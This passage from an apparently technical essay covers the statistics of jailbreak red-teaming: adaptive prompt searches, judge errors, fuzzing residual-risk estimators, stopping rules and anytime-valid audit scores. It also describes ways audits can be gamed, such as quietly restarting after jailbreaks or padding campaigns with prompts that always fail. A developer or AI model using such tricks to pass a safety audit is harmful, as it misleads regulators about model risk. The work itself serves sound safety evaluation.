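Mitra's search favored working prompts somewhat more strongly. It chose each parent through a tournament of three, which normally means drawing three stored prompts at random and using the one with the highest score. When working prompts are rare, this picks them about three times as often as a random draw would. Successes then multiply faster than failures if more than a third of their variants work. But the archive keeps only one prompt per cell, so no family can occupy more than 216 cells. A jackpot could still appear in a count of all successful attempts, but not in the number of stored prompts.

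Partial scores also depart from the bacterial model. Mitra scored ambiguous replies between refusal and compliance, so the search could improve failing prompts step by step until one worked. In that case $\mu$ rises during the search. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave only ambiguous replies, so the search had no higher-scoring prompts to select, and Mitra cautions that a larger search might still have succeeded.

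Judge errors can also multiply. A false positive enters the pool as a working prompt, and if its variants mislead the judge in the same way, they count as successes too. A judge that wrongly flags 1 reply in 1,000 would add about 100 false origins to the 10 real ones in the example. Mitra's judge looked for typical refusal phrases. A manual check of 50 replies found about 12% misclassified, with no refusals scored as compliance. This is evidence against a high false-positive rate, but by the rule of three, 50 replies can at best rule out a rate above 6%.

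### When the clock matters

If a search runs at a steady speed, stopping it by count or by the clock makes little difference, because random delays typically change a total of 100,000 steps by less than 1%. The jackpots are then the same under both rules, because they come from reusing successes, not from variation in the number of steps.

The fixed-time distribution applies when the search speeds up as the pool of prompts grows. Suppose every prompt, including each new variant, has its own AI agent, which takes a random time to make and test a variant. The number of steps completed by a deadline then varies as much as the size of a culture grown from one cell. If the average is 100,000 steps and $\mu$ is 1 in 10,000, about 9% of searches find nothing, compared with 0.005% when the number of steps is fixed. The most likely number of successes is zero instead of 21, although the average is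 about 115 in both cases. Human campaigns could behave similarly if each participant recruits others, who recruit more.

This requires random growth while the search is still small. If the operators double the number of agents every hour on a schedule, all searches reach the same size. If they start with 100 independent agents, the relative spread in final size is only about 10%. A provider's rate limit can also remove most of the difference in size, as a limited food supply does in bacterial cultures. Mitra's searches ran for a set number of rounds of 30 attempts, so they were fixed-sample campaigns regardless of how fast the models ran.

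Recruitment may also depend on success, for example when people join a campaign because they have heard that someone broke the model. Suppose a campaign makes 10,000 attempts by its deadline if nobody succeeds, and $\mu$ is 1 in 10,000. About 37% of campaigns find nothing. If successes attract enough newcomers to raise the average size to 30,000 attempts, a reader who combines the 37% with this average gets

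$$\frac{-\ln 0.37}{30{,}000}\approx\frac{1}{30{,}000},$$

a third of the true rate. The organisers can avoid this by counting only the attempts up to each campaign's first success. Over many campaigns, the number that succeeded divided by the total of those attempts approaches $\mu$.

### Counting origins or counting clean searches

Testers can estimate $\mu$ by dividing the number of independent origins by the number of steps that altered a failing prompt. In the example with 10 expected origins, the typical error is about 32%, regardless of how many successes each origin produced.

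To count independent discoveries, a red team needs to record the parent of every prompt. Checking only the immediate parent isn't enough, because a working prompt can produce a failing variant that then produces a working one, and that second success is probably not an independent discovery. A strict count therefore includes only successes with no working ancestor, and leaves failing descendants of working prompts out of the denominator. Mitra's settings also allowed crossover, which combines two prompts. If either parent works or has a working ancestor, the strict count excludes the result.

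Without these records, testers can group successes by kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) groups failures that call for the same mitigation, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. This helps developers see how many different problems they need to fix, but it can merge separate discoveries of the same weakness. If 10 independent origins fall at random on five equally likely kinds, testers will see about 4.5 kinds on average and underestimate $\mu$ by more than half. Grouping too finely leads them to overestimate it. In software testing, better methods of grouping crashes have cut the number of supposedly unique bugs about tenfold.

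The number of filled cells in a quality-diversity grid is a poor substitute for the number of origins. Changing one feature of a working prompt can move it to a new cell, so a single origin can fill several cells. The count also depends on how finely the designers divided the grid. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a 5×5 grid to study models that score the steps of another model's reasoning, and it cautions that its coverage figure applies only to that grid and not to all possible failures.

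The other remedy is to run many separate searches and estimate the rate from the share that find nothing. These searches differ from independent attempts only after the first success, when reuse, preference for successes and failed variants begin, so these differences don't affect that share. But the searches must be short enough that some find nothing, and a search with 10 expected origins almost always finds at least one jailbreak.

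| How testers use 100,000 steps | Clean searches expected | Typical error in $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|
| One search, counting origins | Almost none | 32% |
| 10 searches of 10,000 steps, using the clean share | 37% | 41% |
| 100 searches of 1,000 steps, using the clean share | 90% | 32% |

A hundred short searches are thus about as precise as counting origins in one long search, and they need no family records. But they measure only the first 1,000 steps. If near misses gradually lead the search towards better prompts, $\mu$ may be much higher at step 50,000, and the short searches would miss this. So testers who want to know what a persistent attacker can achieve should run long searches and record the parents. A few short searches would show whether the early rate is different.

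A third option is to fit the bacterial model to the number of successes in each search, estimating both the mean number of origins and the growth ratio. *Fluctuation analysis* (2013) found that the classical method estimates the mean number of mutations satisfactorily but gives a sizeable bias in the growth ratio. Mutations correspond to origins, and the mean number of origins is the quantity that matters here, so the fit might work for searches with a growing pool. It would be hard to justify for Mitra's archive, where the grid limits growth.

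### Remaining risk in software fuzzing

Software testers have studied adaptive searches in more detail. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find bugs. A blackbox fuzzer makes all its inputs by altering the same starting inputs, or seeds. A greybox fuzzer also records which parts of the code each input reaches, and adds any input that reaches new code to the seeds. It therefore reuses partial progress even before it finds a bug.

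The residual risk is the probability that the next input reveals a new bug. Since this is hard to estimate when no bug has appeared, researchers estimate an upper bound called the discovery probability, the chance that the next input reaches new code. They usually use the Good-Turing estimator, which divides the number of code elements reached exactly once by the number of inputs. If many elements have been reached only once, many others probably haven't been reached yet.

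Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, showed that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk of a greybox campaign. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer before the true risk is that low. They attribute this to adaptive bias, in which the chance of finding a particular bug rises as the fuzzer collects better seeds. Liyanage (2021), in *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing*, describes the experiments, which used the greybox fuzzer LibFuzzer and campaigns of a billion inputs. Böhme's earlier *STADS* (2018) had found that the bias is large at the beginning of a campaign and shrinks as discoveries slow down.

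Böhme and colleagues proposed two kinds of correction. A reset estimator uses only code elements seen once since the fuzzer added its latest seeds. A mean local estimator makes a separate estimate for each seed and weights it by how often the fuzzer picks that seed. Liyanage reported that the Good-Turing version of the mean local estimator almost never underestimated the discovery probability.

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, tested both estimators on eight programs, running 20 greybox campaigns of 24 hours on each. They compared the estimates with how often later inputs reached new code. The reset estimator was at least 100 times too low on every program, and about 2,600 times too low on average (on a logarithmic scale). As they define it, this estimator counts only recent discoveries but divides by all inputs since the start, which probably explains much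 of the error. The mean local estimator was about 70 times too high on average. An estimate that is too high wastes testing time, but one that is too low is more dangerous because it can lead engineers to stop while the risk is still high.

Lee and Böhme reduced the factor of 70 to about 33 with a change that resembles counting origins. One unusual input can reach hundreds of new code elements, and the Good-Turing estimator counts each of them, so they changed it to count the input once. In a 24-hour blackbox run on the font library Freetype2, just 59 inputs produced all 425 code elements that had appeared exactly once. When the fuzzer then ran as many inputs again as it had in those 24 hours, 58 of the new inputs reached new code.

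This change can greatly affect when a campaign stops. In blackbox campaigns on the database program Sqlite3, the discovery probability fell below 1 in 10,000 after about 5.5 hours on average. The new estimator reached that threshold after 5.8 hours. The Good-Turing estimator didn't reach it within 24 hours in any of the 20 campaigns.

The corrections for adaptive searches are still much less accurate than those for blackbox fuzzing, so applying them to jailbreaks without testing would be risky. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests borrowing from ecology, where researchers who find a rare species often search the surrounding area. They correct for this with the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which divides each observation by its probability of being in the sample. A jailbreak search could record the probability of picking each prompt, but the probability of reaching a prompt through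 many generations is much harder to calculate.

If red-teamers can make extra attempts, a simpler option is to freeze the pool at any point and test new variants of its prompts without adding any of them. If they choose the prompts at random with fixed probabilities, the attempts are independent and come from a fixed source. After 30,000 attempts without a success, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the success rate for that pool. If the search then resumes and finds better prompts, the limit no longer applies.

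## Audits that may stop at any moment

Red-teamers who plan 30,000 attempts might stop at 12,000 because the results look convincing, or go on past 30,000 because a jailbreak turned up near the end. Statisticians have argued since the 1940s about whether such decisions change what the results mean.

### The likelihood principle

Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *The Likelihood Principle*, argue that stopping rules usually don't affect the evidence about an unknown rate. The likelihood is the probability of the observed record, treated as a function of the unknown rate. According to the likelihood principle, it contains all the evidence an experiment provides about the rate, so two records whose likelihoods differ only by a constant factor carry the same evidence.

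In their example, an experiment produces nine ones and three zeros, and they test whether the two outcomes are equally likely. The p-value is 7.3% if the experimenter planned to run 12 trials, but 3.4% if the plan was to stop at the third zero. A conventional 5% test therefore rejects the hypothesis only under the second plan, although the results are the same.

The same thing happens with one jailbreak in 200,000 attempts. If the testers fixed the total in advance, the likelihood is $200{,}000\,p(1-p)^{199{,}999}$. If they stopped at the first jailbreak, it is $p(1-p)^{199{,}999}$. The factor of 200,000 doesn't involve $p$, so it doesn't affect comparisons between rates. Under either rule, the record is five times as probable at a rate of 0.5 per 100,000 as at a rate of 2 per 100,000.

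A frequentist test of whether the rate is at least 2 per 100,000 calculates how often a result this favourable to the model would occur at that rate. The probability is 9.2% if the number of attempts was fixed in advance and 1.8% if the campaign was set to stop at its first jailbreak. The confidence limits for attack loops differ for the same reason.

Bayesians normally follow the likelihood principle, because a constant factor in the likelihood cancels out of Bayes' rule. But Berger and Wolpert point out that some standard priors, including the Jeffreys prior, depend on the stopping rule. With one jailbreak in 200,000 attempts, the Jeffreys prior gives a 97.5% upper limit of 2.3 per 100,000 if the number of attempts was fixed in advance, and 1.8 per 100,000 if the campaign was set to stop at the first jailbreak.

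The principle also requires that the decision to stop depend only on recorded data. Berger and Wolpert imagine observations that arrive about once a second if a probability is 0.49 and about once an hour if it is 0.51. The experiment ends at the first observation after one minute. Someone who sees 60 observations needs to know whether they took one minute or 2.5 days. Treating the arrival times as data solves this problem.

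In the one-hour sessions, refusals take 3 minutes and jailbreaks take 30, so an attempt that has run for ten minutes at the deadline must be a jailbreak in progress. An analyst who uses the full record would count it, which would correct the bias that comes from keeping only the finished attempts.

### Whether a determined tester can mislead a Bayesian

Real experiments end for many reasons. Berger and Wolpert mention convincing data, lack of money and a dinner date. They consider it strange that a frequentist can't analyse the results without knowing what the experimenter would have done if the results had been different.

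The statistician Peter Armitage had objected to this view in a debate published in 1962 as *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*. Armitage said that if someone deliberately continues sampling until the data are far enough from a hypothesis, then "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that". Suppose an experimenter measures a quantity whose true value is zero and stops only when the average is two standard errors away from zero. The average is certain to get that far eventually, and a Bayesian who started with a flat prior would then always report a 95% interval that excludes zero.

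Leonard Savage replied with the example of an urn that contains either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. An experimenter draws one ball at a time and puts it back. Each red draw multiplies the evidence that the urn is mostly red by three, and each black draw divides it by three. An experimenter who keeps drawing until the evidence exceeds 10 to 1 needs three more red draws than black. If the urn is mostly black, the chance of ever getting there is 1 in 27. In general, the chance of ever reaching 10-to-1 evidence for a false hypothesis is at most a tenth.

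David Cox answered that the Bayesian had partly prejudged the issue. A flat prior gives very little probability to values extremely close to zero, which are the values that a long experiment of Armitage's kind makes plausible. George Barnard, from whom Savage had learned the principle in 1952, now restricted it to cases with clearly specified alternatives. The alternatives are clear for jailbreak rates, since $p$ can be any number from 0 to 1. Barnard's exception would apply to a check of the statistical model itself, such as whether the rate stayed constant.

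The best-known argument for the likelihood principle is a proof that Allan Birnbaum published in 1962. Suppose a coin toss decides whether testers make 200,000 attempts or stop at the first jailbreak. Once they know the result of the toss, only the campaign they ran should matter. But if the record is one jailbreak in 200,000 attempts, they learn nothing more about $p$ from knowing which campaign it came from. Birnbaum concluded that this record must provide the same evidence about $p$ whichever campaign produced it.

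Mayo (2014), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, disputes Birnbaum's proof of the principle. Mayo argues that one step treats the two records as equivalent by averaging over both possible campaigns, while the other step forbids that average. A frequentist can accept the idea behind each step where it applies without accepting the conclusion. Birnbaum also later rejected the principle, because it gave no way to control the probability of error.

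The likelihood view is persuasive for a reader who wants to draw conclusions about one model from one published record, because the record is the same whatever the testers intended.

A regulator who accepts audits from many developers also cares about how often unsafe models will pass. *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* (2017) argues that even a Bayesian should care about stopping rules when their decision policy can influence how people with different interests choose to stop. A developer who knows what evidence the regulator will accept can choose a stopping rule accordingly.

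### A score that testers can check after every attempt

Repeated checking undermines ordinary tests. *Error statistics doesn't blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025) states the frequentist position that the real significance level is the probability of finding a significant result at any point up to the end.

Suppose testers want to show that a model's jailbreak rate is below $p_0$, and the true rate is exactly $p_0$. They run an ordinary 5% test after every attempt and stop as soon as the model passes. The chance of a wrong pass is 5% if they give up at the first jailbreak, 7.6% if they give up at the second and 10.7% if they give up at the fourth. If they never give up, the model is certain to pass eventually.

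A different kind of test lets the testers check the results as often as they like. They choose a rate $p_1$ below $p_0$ and start with a score of 1. After each failed attack they multiply the score by $(1-p_1)/(1-p_0)$, which is slightly more than 1. After each jailbreak they multiply it by $p_1/p_0$, which is less than 1. If the score reaches 20, they conclude that the rate is below $p_0$.

The proof that this is wrong at most 5% of the time is short. If the true rate $p$ is at least $p_0$, the average factor for the next attempt is

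$$p\,\frac{p_1}{p_0}+(1-p)\,\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\le 1.$$

At $p=p_0$ the two terms are $p_1$ and $1-p_1$, which add up to 1, and a higher $p$ gives more weight to the smaller factor. The average score therefore never rises above its starting value of 1, even if the testers freeze it when it reaches 20. The score is never negative, so if more than 5% of campaigns reached 20, those campaigns alone would push the average above $0.05\times20=1$, which is impossible.

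This result is a case of Ville's inequality (1939), and statisticians call such a score an e-process. It has the same form as Savage's evidence ratio, with 20 in place of 10. However, *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) notes that Bayesian evidence ratios can lose their frequentist guarantee unless the hypothesis under test is a single value and the prior doesn't depend on the sample size.

The attempts don't have to be independent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which uses a similar score to certify AI agents, requires only a limit on each trial's average result given everything that came before. A limit on the overall average isn't enough. Suppose a model is completely breakable with probability $p_0$ and otherwise unbreakable. Before the campaign, every attempt has probability $p_0$ of success. After one failure, that probability is zero, so all later attempts will fail and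 the score will climb to 20.

A certificate of this kind is also permanent. The software in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* kept one in place through 340 later failures in a row. Keeping it is consistent with the 5% guarantee, which covers the whole campaign, but anyone relying on the certificate would want to know about the failures.

### The cost of freedom to stop

The number of attempts needed depends on $p_1$. With $p_1=0$, each failed attack multiplies the score by $1/(1-p_0)$, so a campaign with no jailbreaks reaches 20 after about $3/p_0$ attempts. The rule of three requires the same number, so checking along the way adds no attempts. But a single jailbreak multiplies the score by zero, and it can then never reach 20.

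With $p_1=p_0/2$, a jailbreak only halves the score. Each failed attack raises it by a factor of about $e^{p_0/2}$, so a campaign with no jailbreaks needs about $6/p_0$ attempts, and each jailbreak adds about $1.4/p_0$ more. For a $p_0$ of 1 in 10,000, that is 60,000 attempts plus 14,000 per jailbreak.

Testers cannot run both versions and report whichever reaches 20 first, because that could double the error rate. They can instead start each score at one half and add the two, since the total still starts at 1 and never rises on average. The table gives the number of attempts needed to pass a model, in multiples of $1/p_0$.

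| Jailbreaks found | Total fixed in advance | Score with $p_1=0$ | Score with $p_1=p_0/2$ | Half on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 4.7 | Can't pass | 7.4 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 6.3 | Can't pass | 8.8 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 10.5 | Can't pass | 12.9 | 14.3 |

The combined score looks like the best choice for testers who expect no jailbreaks but don't want one to ruin the audit.

If testers find one jailbreak in 200,000 attempts, the score with $p_1=p_0/2$ rules out rates above 3.7 per 100,000, whatever ended the campaign. The corresponding one-sided limits are 2.4 per 100,000 if the testers fixed the number of attempts in advance and 1.5 if they stopped at the first jailbreak. A reader who doesn't know the stopping rule can use 3.7, provided the testers chose the ratio between $p_1$ and $p_0$ before seeing the results.

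The number of attempts needed also depends on the true rate. If the true rate is half of $p_0$, the score takes about $19.5/p_0$ attempts on average to reach 20. A campaign fixed at about that many attempts would pass such a model only 82% of the time, so here being able to stop at any moment requires few extra attempts. If the true rate is above about 72% of $p_0$, the score tends to fall, and some campaigns never pass the model. At 80% of $p_0$, about 60% of campaigns never do.

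*Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) measured a related increase in sample size in tests of whether a model update changes behaviour outside its declared scope. When the true rate of such changes was half the tolerated rate, a test for one tolerance fixed in advance needed a median of 1,070 samples, while a method that covered every possible tolerance at once needed 2,340. The paper attributes the extra samples to adapting to an unknown rate, not to being able to stop at any moment.

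### Adaptive audits and fixed pools

In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) use such scores when auditors choose each test case based on earlier results. They test two opposing hypotheses. One is that the model performs acceptably on every sufficiently large group of inputs. The other is that the auditor's strategy will find a group on which it doesn't. The audit ends when the score against either hypothesis reaches 20.

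The model can fail the audit at any time, but it can pass only after the auditor has used a preset budget of $m$ cases. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test could usefully pass a model earlier, because an auditor who learns from past results might still find a weakness later.

Zhou and colleagues simulated models with weaknesses in chemistry questions and ran 100 audits per setting. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could expose it in 15 to 25 cases. Adaptive auditors did much better than those who followed a fixed sampling plan, who often missed the weakness and passed flawed models. A pass is a correct report of what those particular audits found, but the researchers warn against reading it as evidence that a model is robust.

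They also audited a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The required accuracy was 83%. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% by category. An auditor who tested only the 58% category, and knew that figure, would need about 17 cases on average to show that it missed the requirement, so small audits can work when failures are this common.

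For rare jailbreaks, an audit can fail a model after far fewer attempts than it needs to pass one. In a test of whether the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, with a score designed for an alternative of 1 in 100, one jailbreak multiplies the score by 100. A single success within about the first 160 attempts is therefore enough to reject the model, while passing it takes at least 30,000 attempts.

*CELEUS* (2026) estimates a model's average performance on a fixed pool of questions, with an interval that stays valid however often the evaluator checks it. It selects questions more often when its predictions for them are uncertain, and corrects for the uneven sampling by dividing by each question's probability of selection. It reached the target precision with 54–62% fewer evaluated samples than the baselines. Adding predictions from smaller models reduced the number of samples by a further 10–23%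 relative to the version without them.

To generalise from the pool to all questions of the same kind, *CELEUS* adds a margin that depends on the pool's size. If half of a 5% error allowance goes to this step, the margin is 1.5 percentage points for a pool of 10,000. A margin of 1 in 10,000 would require a pool of about 220 million, so the method suits common failures much better than rare jailbreaks.

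In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) found that choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than more adaptive rules. If a rule is very unlikely to select some questions, the score has to change in small steps in case one of them is selected.

### Stopping when an estimate looks precise

Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes optstop, Bayesian software from the UK AI Security Institute. It stops testing when the 97% credible interval for a model's performance is narrower than a chosen width (5 percentage points in the main experiment). It can also stop when further testing barely narrows the interval. In nine settings with about 2,000 planned trials each, it would have removed 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the estimates by an average of 0.6 percentage points.

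Pilditch justifies this with the stopping rule principle, but notes that the principle strictly applies only to models with fixed priors. The software's calculation for individual questions uses a prior that depends on the data. In simulations, its 94% intervals for yes-or-no results contained the true value only about 80% of the time, so testers shouldn't read them as frequentist guarantees.

The greatest danger for jailbreak testing is that a run of failed attacks narrows the interval very quickly, so the software may stop before a rare success appears. To counter this, Pilditch multiplies the interval's width by five whenever the estimated rate is below 1%. The main experiment didn't trigger this safeguard because its lowest success rate was about 5%, but Pilditch tested it separately.

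A simple calculation suggests that the default settings are still too loose for rare jailbreaks. If every rate is equally likely at the start, the 97% interval shrinks to 5 percentage points after about 70 failed attacks, or about 350 with the safeguard. A model with a jailbreak rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 70% chance of producing no jailbreaks in 350 attacks. The software's statistical model for yes-or-no results also keeps each question's rate above 0.25%, so it can't represent a rate of 1 in 10,000.

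### Errors that remain

A judge that misses jailbreaks breaks the 5% guarantee. If the score uses $p_1=p_0/2$ and the model's true rate is exactly $p_0$, a judge that catches 90% of jailbreaks raises the chance of eventually passing the model from 5% to about 14%. At 80% the chance is about 40%, and below about 72% a wrong pass is certain if testing continues long enough. Testers can prevent this by testing against $t\,p_0$ instead of $p_0$, where $t$ is the share of jailbreaks that the judge catches. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) makes a similar adjustment to the threshold in tests with a fixed sample.

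False alarms make a model look less safe than it is. If the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 1,000, even a perfectly safe model has almost no chance of passing a test that requires a jailbreak rate below 1 in 10,000.

Unrecorded attempts are just as damaging. If a developer uses the score with $p_1=0$ and quietly starts again after every jailbreak, a model with a rate of exactly $p_0$ has a 5% chance of passing on each try and a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 tries. The guarantee holds only if the score carries over from one try to the next.

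Deadlines can also leave attempts out of the data. Discarding the one attempt in progress when a single campaign ends is harmless, because the 5% covers every point at which the score could have reached 20. But discarding one at the end of every session can make the jailbreak rate look too low. In the one-hour sessions, the finished attempts contain only 55% as many jailbreaks as they should, so the audit would eventually pass a model whose true rate is $p_0$.

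Unrepresentative attempts have the same effect. If half the attempts repeat prompts that the model always refuses, the average rate falls to $p_0/2$, and the score reaches 20 after about $19.5/p_0$ attempts. The arithmetic is correct for the prompts that the testers used, but the model is no safer against the attacks they meant to test.
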